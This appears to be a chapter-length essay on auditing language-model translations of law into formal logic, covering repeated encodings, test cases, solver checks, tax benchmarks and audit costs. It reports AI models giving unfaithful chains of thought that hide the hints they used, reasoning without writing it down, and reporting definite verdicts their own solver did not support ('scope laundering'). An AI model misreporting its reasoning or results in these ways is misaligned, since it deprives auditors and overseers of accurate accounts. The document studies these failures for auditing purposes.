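Another test compares several separately produced encodings instead of the two from a round trip. If the encoders' errors were independent, agreement would be excellent evidence that the encodings were right. For example, if five models each misread one yes-or-no question in ten, all five would be right on 59 per cent of questions and all wrong on one in 100,000, so a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 59,000 times.

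Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to err independently. Suppose that they all share a misreading on 5 per cent of questions, and that on the rest each errs independently 5 per cent of the time. Each model is wrong on roughly one question in ten, but a unanimous answer from five of them is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. With ten models the figure rises to about 8 per cent, because independent errors prevent unanimity on more of the other questions but not on those that all the models misread.

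Amazon's system for checking chatbots looks more like the second case. When Bayless and colleagues required three translations to agree, wrong approvals fell only from 27 to 10 among the 558 decisions where the system should have refused. If three models erred independently at the original rate, all three would be wrong in about one decision in 9,000. The requirement also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Some of the 10 wrong approvals may come from the encoded policy rather than from habits the models share.

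The comparison also has to cover the formulas themselves, not only the solver's verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) illustrates this with a formula in which ">" has become "<". Both versions can be satisfied, so the solver returns the same verdict for each, although one means "faster than" and the other "slower than".

Disagreement between encodings is easier to interpret than agreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses it to find ambiguities in the safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure. Its program, VERIMED, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 encode each requirement five times, on a setting that makes the output vary, and the solver Z3 compares every pair of encodings. Of the 64 requirements, 12 produced more than one distinct encoding. Two requirements set limits for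 detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the encodings differed at exactly 200, which Z3 returned as the example. A byelaw that let robots of "0 to 20 kg" use the paths freely and required a permit for those of "20 to 50 kg" would have the same fault, because it would be unclear whether a 20 kg robot needed a permit.

VERIMED then has the model rewrite each ambiguous requirement until all five encodings agree, which worked for all 12. The new wording is clear, but the model may have chosen the wrong limit, so a person still reviews it. When the source is a statute, the encoder cannot adopt the rewritten version, so the disputed case goes to a lawyer.

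Repeated encoding also misses ambiguities that a model usually resolves the same way. If the model chooses the less common reading one time in ten, all five encodings will agree 59 per cent of the time. Using different models helps. The nine-model comparison, for example, exposed the dispute over police use of biometric data.

### Tests with known answers

The answer in a decided case or official example doesn't come from the encoders, so it can expose a misreading they all share. But the available cases and examples may leave some errors untested. Suppose the park rule with its exception for ambulances is B ↔ (V ∧ P ∧ ¬A), and courts have convicted a driver who took a car into the park, acquitted one who stayed on the street, and acquitted an ambulance crew. If an encoder omits the vehicle condition V and writes B ↔ (P ∧ ¬A), the formula passes all three tests, although it classifies everyone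 who walks in the park as an offender. No decided case reveals the mistake, because nobody prosecutes people for walking there.

An encoder can look for such gaps by damaging the formula on purpose. Deleting P makes the driver on the street guilty, and deleting ¬A makes the ambulance crew guilty, so the existing tests detect both deletions. Deleting V changes none of the three results. The solver can then search for a case where the damaged formula and the original give different results, and it will find someone on foot in the park. Anyone can judge that case, which becomes the fourth test.

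Amazon's system generates test scenarios from the encoded policy and asks the user whether each outcome is right. If the user says no, the fault lies in the encoded policy. If the user instead tests the policy with a question in plain English, a wrong answer might also come from the model's translation of the question. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) has a language model write both the encoding and the examples that test it, and reports near-perfect precision on logical reasoning tasks. This is riskier in law, because a model that interprets "vehicle" as something that must carry passengers will write examples that fit that reading.

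A new judgment can break many tests at once. Tests drawn from the Dutch childcare cases before October 2019 would all have had full repayment as the expected result. An encoder who corrected the formula after the Council of State changed its reading would have seen all of them fail, which normally means that the correction is wrong. The encoder can instead record which reading of the law each test relies on and withdraw the tests that rely on an overruled one. This leaves the fewest tests for the part of the law that has just changed, and a single judgment provides only a few replacements. The encoder can at least run the old and new formulas on past files to identify the people whose results would differ.

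### The smallest missing assumption

A proof may also fail because the text leaves something unsaid, and a solver can help find what is missing. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique to correct language models' answers. When an answer contains a contradiction, the program looks for a minimal set of claims whose removal would resolve it. For example, an answer might claim that the robot is a vehicle, that its route crosses the park, and that the route is lawful. Under B ↔ (V ∧ P), these claims cannot all be true, and dropping any one of them resolves the contradiction.

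*Know Your Limits* builds on this technique by proposing to show a lawyer the smallest set of extra assumptions needed to reach a conclusion, which requires a different search. The solver receives the text, the opposite of the desired conclusion and a list of candidate assumptions. It looks for the smallest group of candidates that makes the opposite impossible without contradicting the text. Somebody has to write the list, and it must not contain the conclusion itself, because the solver could then always prove that the robot may cross by assuming "the robot may cross".

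Of 400 contract questions that the study relabelled, 89 changed from a definite answer to "neutral" under the strict definition. Some of the missing assumptions are trivial. One contract covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and to conclude that it covers spoken information, one must assume that speech is a form of disclosure. Other assumptions need checking by a lawyer. If a recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, one must assume that the agreement states that purpose to conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The trained annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the labels, mostly over whether the text supported a conclusion without extra assumptions. *Know Your Limits* presents the idea as future work and reports no trial with lawyers.

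The search cannot find assumptions already in the encoding. In one example, a contract required either party to return materials on request. The model's encoding added permissions and a rule that some duties continue after the contract ends, neither of which appears in the clause. If a conclusion follows from these additions, the search returns no missing assumptions and the lawyer never sees the additions. One remedy is to link each formula to the source words it encodes and send the lawyer every formula that cannot be linked.

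Conversely, the solver can search for an assumption that would defeat a proof. In the consultancy example, that assumption would be the unwritten condition that the employee needs the documents for the client's project. But the solver can test this condition only if somebody has thought to include it in the list of assumptions to try.

### Rules that conflict or never apply

Some faults show up without any outside information. Hall and Eiers have the solver ask four questions about a set of rules:

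- Can all the rules hold at the same time?
- Can the situation that triggers a rule ever arise?
- Is it possible to break the rule?
- Does the rule add anything to the others?

The haemodialysis requirements passed the first three checks, but two of the 64 were redundant. One of the two required an alarm if the pressure in a vein line fell below a limit. Another requirement was that the pressure always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The encoding treated this as always true, so the pressure could never fall far enough to trigger the alarm. An engineer would probably want both requirements, because the alarm is there in case the pressure does fall too low.

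Statutes often pair a prohibition with a penalty for breaking it. If an encoder writes a byelaw banning vehicles from a park as the fact that no vehicle is ever there, a second rule that fines drivers £10 for being there can never apply. The solver's warning about the second rule shows that the encoder has encoded a duty as a fact, the problem that deontic logic was designed to avoid.

Contradictions are harder to interpret. *VERUS-LM* (2025) treats a contradiction as a translation error and prompts the model to try again, explaining which statements conflict. This is reasonable for a logic puzzle, but two byelaws may in fact conflict, and a model that removes the conflict misstates the law. The program by Bayless and colleagues reports contradictions to the user instead. It also lists terms that no rule uses and groups of rules that share no terms with the others, both common signs that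 a model has used two names for one thing.

Consistent rules can still be badly wrong. Hall and Eiers wrote one faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and inserted them one at a time. For example, one requirement was that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. All 64 altered sets remained consistent. Comparing each faulty encoding with the original exposed 63 of the errors, but someone encoding a statute has no correct encoding to compare with.

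### Which errors each method can find

| Error | Round trip | Independent encodings | Known answers | Missing assumptions | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder's slip, such as "or" for "and" | Sometimes | Usually | If a test depends on it | Rarely | Only if it causes a conflict or a dead rule |
| Ambiguous wording | Sometimes | If the encoders choose different readings | If a court or lawmaker has chosen | No | No |
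| Unstated assumption | No | If only some encoders add it | If a test depends on it | If it is on the list | No |
| Misreading that all encoders share | No | No | If a test depends on it | No | Rarely |
| Shared misreading of a point that nobody with authority has decided | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

The error in the last row affects only some verdicts. The street route complies whatever "vehicle" means, but a proof that the robot may cross the park would depend on a question that no court has decided.

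## Auditing a formal proof and auditing written legal reasoning

Even if encoders test their work thoroughly, an outside auditor, such as a regulator's inspector, may want to check a particular verdict herself. She can ask for a formal proof or for a written legal argument of the kind a language model produces in seconds.

Suppose the delivery robot's software has to justify the street route. In the formal version, the auditor receives the formula B ↔ (V ∧ P), the facts V and not-P, and the verdict not-B. She reruns the solver, which takes a fraction of a second, and compares the formula with the byelaw and the facts with a map. For the robot's next journey, she has to compare only the facts with the map, because she has already checked the formula.

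In the written version, the auditor reads that the byelaw bans vehicles from the park, that a court held in 2019 that the pavement outside a park is not part of it, and that the route therefore complies. She has to check whether the decision exists, whether its holding is reported accurately, whether a higher court has since overruled it, and whether the conclusion follows. She also has to look for omissions, such as a second clause that keeps vehicles off the pavement. An encoding can omit that clause too, but she has to check it for omissions only once, whereas the written argument for the next journey may rest on a different decision and need a new audit.

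The paragraph also doesn't establish how the software chose the route. It may have picked the street for some other reason and written the legal argument afterwards. One advantage of logic programs, according to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026), is that the steps an auditor can inspect are the steps that produced the verdict. But this is true only of the program. If a language model entered "not a vehicle" as a fact, the solver's steps don't show why, and any explanation from the model is written reasoning with the same problem.

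### Whether the text produced the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the reasoning that led to the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. In a legal setting, the hint might be a remark in the instructions that the operator would prefer to cross the park.

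According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young, which measured faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent in 12 open-weight models and found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. In another experiment the paper cites, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful chains of thought tend to be longer, so a long explanation is no reassurance.

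Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, had models answer over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people a little over three minutes, and the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year for six years. Their median projections exceed seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with substantial uncertainty. The benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, coding and strategic reasoning. But deciding whether a pavement belongs to a park probably takes a person less than three minutes, so a model could settle that step internally, regardless of the reasoning it then wrote.

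An auditor can't simply look up how faithful a given model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports. An outside team led by Mayne evaluated 18 frontier models, which suggests that auditors could obtain comparable figures without the developers' help.

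An argument can be good even if it is unfaithful to how the software reached its conclusion. If the auditor only wants to know whether the street route is lawful, and she checks every step and authority herself, she doesn't need to know how the software arrived at the argument. Lean's kernel also checks every step, so it accepts a valid proof from any author. Faithfulness matters when the auditor has no time to check everything, or when she uses the text to predict what the software will do next. It also matters if a court treats the chain of thought as evidence of what the agent knew or intended.

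### Decisions that do not exist

Some written legal arguments cite law that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about such filings. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 eleven months later, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

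The flow of new cases now seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases reach the database late. If the four figures, which total 1,390, cover the whole database, 944 cases date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so more than 200 older cases were added later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

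Invented decisions are also the easiest error to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it cannot find. Other errors take longer to find. An auditor has to read a decision to learn whether it supports the point it is cited for. Finding out whether a later court has set it aside usually requires a paid database. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that an argument concedes too much. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Wang and Gilpin likewise think that lookups have largely solved the problem of invented citations, and that the harder problem is real sources cited for more than they support.

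Tools built for lawyers help, but earlier versions were unreliable. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Having a model correct its own text is a poor substitute for reading the result. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the cited decisions, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

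Encodings can also contain invented law, as Colorado's did with its asset limits for cancer patients. But an auditor can find such a rule in one place, and deleting it corrects every later verdict.

### One hundred tax cases

Jurayj and colleagues compared direct answers with computed ones on the same legal questions. They used SARA, a benchmark built on nine sections of the American tax code, and selected the 100 cases that ask how much tax somebody owes. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar. The models worked in three ways:

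- In the direct method, the model read the statutes and the facts and calculated the tax itself.
- In the second method, the model translated the relevant statutes and the facts into a Prolog program, which then calculated the tax. If the program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.
- In the third method, the program used an encoding of the statutes that people had written by hand. The model translated only the facts, with five similar cases as examples.

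Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system would cost a firm that paid for its mistakes. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than both $5,000 and 10 per cent of the true amount, the cost is a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. If the system declines to answer, the cost is $270, which is what the average American spends to file a return. For a true tax of $30,000, an answer of $32,000 costs $2,000, an answer of $24,000 costs $1,200, and an answer of $26,000 costs nothing.

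| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, generated program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3, hand-made statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, generated program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, hand-made statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

Three quarters of GPT-5's direct answers were exactly right, but they cost $299.11 per case, more than the $270 a firm would pay if it declined every case. A few large mistakes account for much of such costs, so the estimates are rough. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the $299.11 figure extends about $288 either way, and the two program-based results for o3 are too close to tell apart.

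Generating a program helped o3 on every measure. GPT-5 gave fewer correct answers that way than directly, but also fewer wrong ones, and declined a third of the cases. With the hand-made statutes, its five refusals account for $13.50 of the $15.78 per case, so its nine wrong answers cost only $228 in total. (The paper's discussion attributes the $15.78 to a version that required two matching answers, but its results give $29.28 for that version.) Requiring different methods to agree was stricter still. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure directly and with the hand-made statutes, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, but declined 53. Zero errors in 47 answers is compatible with a true error rate of about 6 per cent.

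The cost measure suits a firm that sells tax advice better than it suits a compliance auditor. In the example above, it assigns no cost to the answer of $26,000, although the taxpayer has paid $4,000 less than the law requires.

For an auditor, the two program-based methods differ more than one would guess from their scores. Generated programs translate the statutes afresh for each case, so she would have to read up to 100 different encodings of the same nine sections. With the hand-made version, she reads one encoding and then the facts of each case. She cannot skip the facts, because the nine remaining errors almost certainly came from them, since the hand-made rules agree with SARA's answer key and Prolog did the arithmetic.

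That agreement results from how the benchmark was built. Its creators edited the ambiguities out of the statutes and calculated the correct answers from the hand-made encoding, so nobody could dispute the encoding's reading of the law the way lawyers can dispute a reading of the real tax code. The experiment provides good evidence about extracting facts and doing sums, but almost none about interpretation.

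The models are also old. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better at all three methods. If a newer model answered 98 of the 100 cases correctly without a program, accuracy would no longer be much of a reason to use a program. An auditor would still have a reason, because she couldn't tell the two wrong answers from the other 98 without redoing the calculations.

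### Verdicts that the formulas do not support

A model can also write formulas and then report a result that does not follow from them. *Know Your Limits* measured how often this happens with its questions about real non-disclosure agreements, where a conclusion follows from a clause, contradicts it or is neutral. The study's strict relabelling changed 109 of the 400 original answers (27 per cent). Of these, 89 became neutral, 18 changed from neutral to a definite answer and two reversed.

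Even under strict logic, the two annotators disagreed on 19 per cent of the labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.627. Two people guessing at the same rates would agree about 49 per cent of the time, so the annotators achieved a little over 60 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. Auditors who check by eye whether a conclusion follows from a clause should expect to disagree fairly often.

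Using the Z3 solver improved on answering from the text for only one of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63.1 per cent of the questions when it answered from the text, 83.0 per cent when it reasoned over its own formulas, and 74.5 per cent when Z3 computed the verdict from those formulas. The other four models did worse with Z3 than from the text, scoring between 42.1 and 60.3 per cent, while answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48. One reason is that the models could not always write code that ran. After three attempts at repair, 28.7 per cent of Llama's output was still unusable.

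But the solver's mistakes were less dangerous. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered from the text, it gave a definite verdict on a neutral question in 17 per cent of all cases. With Z3, this fell to about 2 per cent. The opposite mistake, calling a definite question neutral, rose from 14 to 29 per cent. An agent that acts only on definite verdicts would therefore take far fewer unsupported actions but miss more permitted ones.

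For the scores on reasoning over formulas, each model was instructed to classify the conclusion by running the solver. The models often reported a definite logical verdict when Z3, run on the same formulas, returned neutral. *Know Your Limits* calls this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen without the invalid inputs. Some of the accuracy that seemed to come from formal reasoning therefore came from ordinary reading. An auditor cannot detect this from the model's report but can detect it immediately by rerunning the solver.

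### Can people read an encoding?

Dividing the work between an auditor and a solver assumes that a person can read an encoding and understand what it permits. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* tested this assumption with access-control policies for cloud storage. The 41 participants were graduate students and current or former software engineers with moderate experience of such policies.

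The first task was to find everything that a policy allowed. Several restrictive statements distracted attention from a broad one that gave access to all the storage. The second task was to list what a newer policy had added or removed compared with an older one. The newer policy looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer was "nothing".

The participants first read the policies themselves and then repeated the tasks with a tool that summarizes what a policy allows. The tool converts the policy into an exact pattern that matches every permitted file name. In one example, this pattern had over 4,000 characters. A language model shortens the pattern, and the tool counts how many file names match both the short and exact patterns. If the overlap is too small, the tool returns the exact pattern instead.

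| Sub-task | Correct from the policy itself | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name a file outside the intended folder that it exposes | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Recognize that nothing was added | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Recognize that nothing was removed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance. The participants also saw each policy twice, always with the summary second, so familiarity must explain some of the remaining improvement, though probably not a rise from 39 to 93 per cent. The first column matters more for compliance. The participants were software engineers reading short policies in a format they knew, yet most of them thought that a mere rewording had changed what the policy allowed. Being able to inspect an encoding therefore does not ensure that a reviewer understands it.

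Having a language model do the reading would not have helped much either. In the same study, reasoning models such as Grok 3 correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a given request only 59 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Lawyers who read Catala have some advantages over the engineers, because Catala's layout lets them compare code and article line by line, and they usually have a programmer to ask. In the housing allowance example, a lawyer can see that `under condition children >= 3` matches "three or more children". But whether `children` includes an adult student depends on a definition elsewhere in the program. Reading one article at a time also doesn't show how all the exceptions combine. A summary of the kind the engineers received could help with both problems, for example by listing the households whose payment would change if adult students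 counted. But such a summary describes only what the program does, and the lawyer still has to know what the law requires. The access-policy study did not test that knowledge, because each policy defined its own correct answers.

Plain-English summaries of formal proofs can introduce errors that the proofs do not contain. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small model to explain formal results about financial compliance in plain English. To test each explanation, a second model reconstructed the formal result from the explanation alone, and a program checked the reconstruction for facts that were not in the original. Of 420 explanations, 90.0 per cent passed, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best of 16 combinations of general language models. Some of the failures were false alarms. But an error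 in an explanation can mislead an auditor who reads only the English, even if the proof is valid.

People may also trust a formal result more than they should. *Know Your Limits* warns that users may take symbolic output to be infallible because it looks formal, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. Michigan's staff took part in many wrong fraud findings, which suggests the same problem. One precaution is to print the premises beside the verdict, so that readers see "lawful, assuming that the robot is not a vehicle" instead of "verified" and can question the assumption.

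### Reading once and reading every time

Whether a formal audit saves money depends mostly on how many cases share the encoding. Suppose an auditor's time costs £2 a minute. She needs 40 hours (£4,800) to compare the encoding with the law, and three minutes (£6) to check the facts of each case. She needs half an hour (£60) to read one written argument and look up its authorities. For n cases, the formal audit costs £4,800 + £6n and the written audit costs £60n, so the formal audit is cheaper for 89 or more cases. For 10,000 cases, it costs £64,800 and the written audit costs £600,000.

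On the same figures, having a second lawyer independently read the whole encoding adds £4,800, or 48p per case across 10,000 cases, compared with £60 per case for a second reader of every written argument. A second reading is also more necessary for the encoding than for a written argument, because a mistake in the encoding affects every case to which the faulty rule applies.

Sampling narrows the gap only a little. If the auditor reads 300 of the 10,000 written arguments, she pays £18,000 and gets a good estimate of the error rate, but she doesn't learn which of the other 9,700 are wrong. Reading the encoding and checking the facts of 300 cases costs £6,600 and leaves only the facts of the other 9,700 unchecked.

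The formal audit saves less money when cases are routine or the law changes often. For a routine case, the written argument may be two sentences that cite only the byelaw, and reading it may take five minutes. The formal audit then saves only £4 per case and needs 1,200 cases to pay off. Encodings handle routine cases best, but written arguments are also easiest to check in those cases. If the legislature changes the law every 50 cases and the auditor has to reread everything each time, the formal audit in the original example never becomes cheaper. Catala's layout limits the rereading to the amended articles, unless the amendment changes a definition that many others depend on.

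The formal audit also leaves some cases to a lawyer. Let q be the share of cases that turn on an open input predicate and need a written argument as well. The break-even number of cases is then:

n = 4,800 / (54 − 60q)

If one case in five needs an argument, the formal audit takes less total work than reading every argument from the 115th case on. If nine in ten do, it never takes less, because checking the facts and then reading most of the arguments is as much work as reading all of them.

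This calculation assumes that somebody recognizes the cases that need an argument. The drone that escapes a definition of vehicles based on wheels would pass the auditor's three-minute check, because the recorded facts are true. A written argument starts from the byelaw and the particular machine, so it may mention that the drone flies at head height through a crowd and discuss the byelaw's purpose. It may also overlook these points, but the reader will at least be reading about drones.

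An operator could combine the two by having a language model write a short note on anything in each case that the encoders are unlikely to have considered, and sending the flagged cases to a lawyer. The note would have all the weaknesses of written reasoning, but its errors would do less harm. A needless flag costs £60 of a lawyer's time, and a missed one leaves the auditor no worse off than with the proof alone, provided she does not skip her own checks because nothing was flagged.
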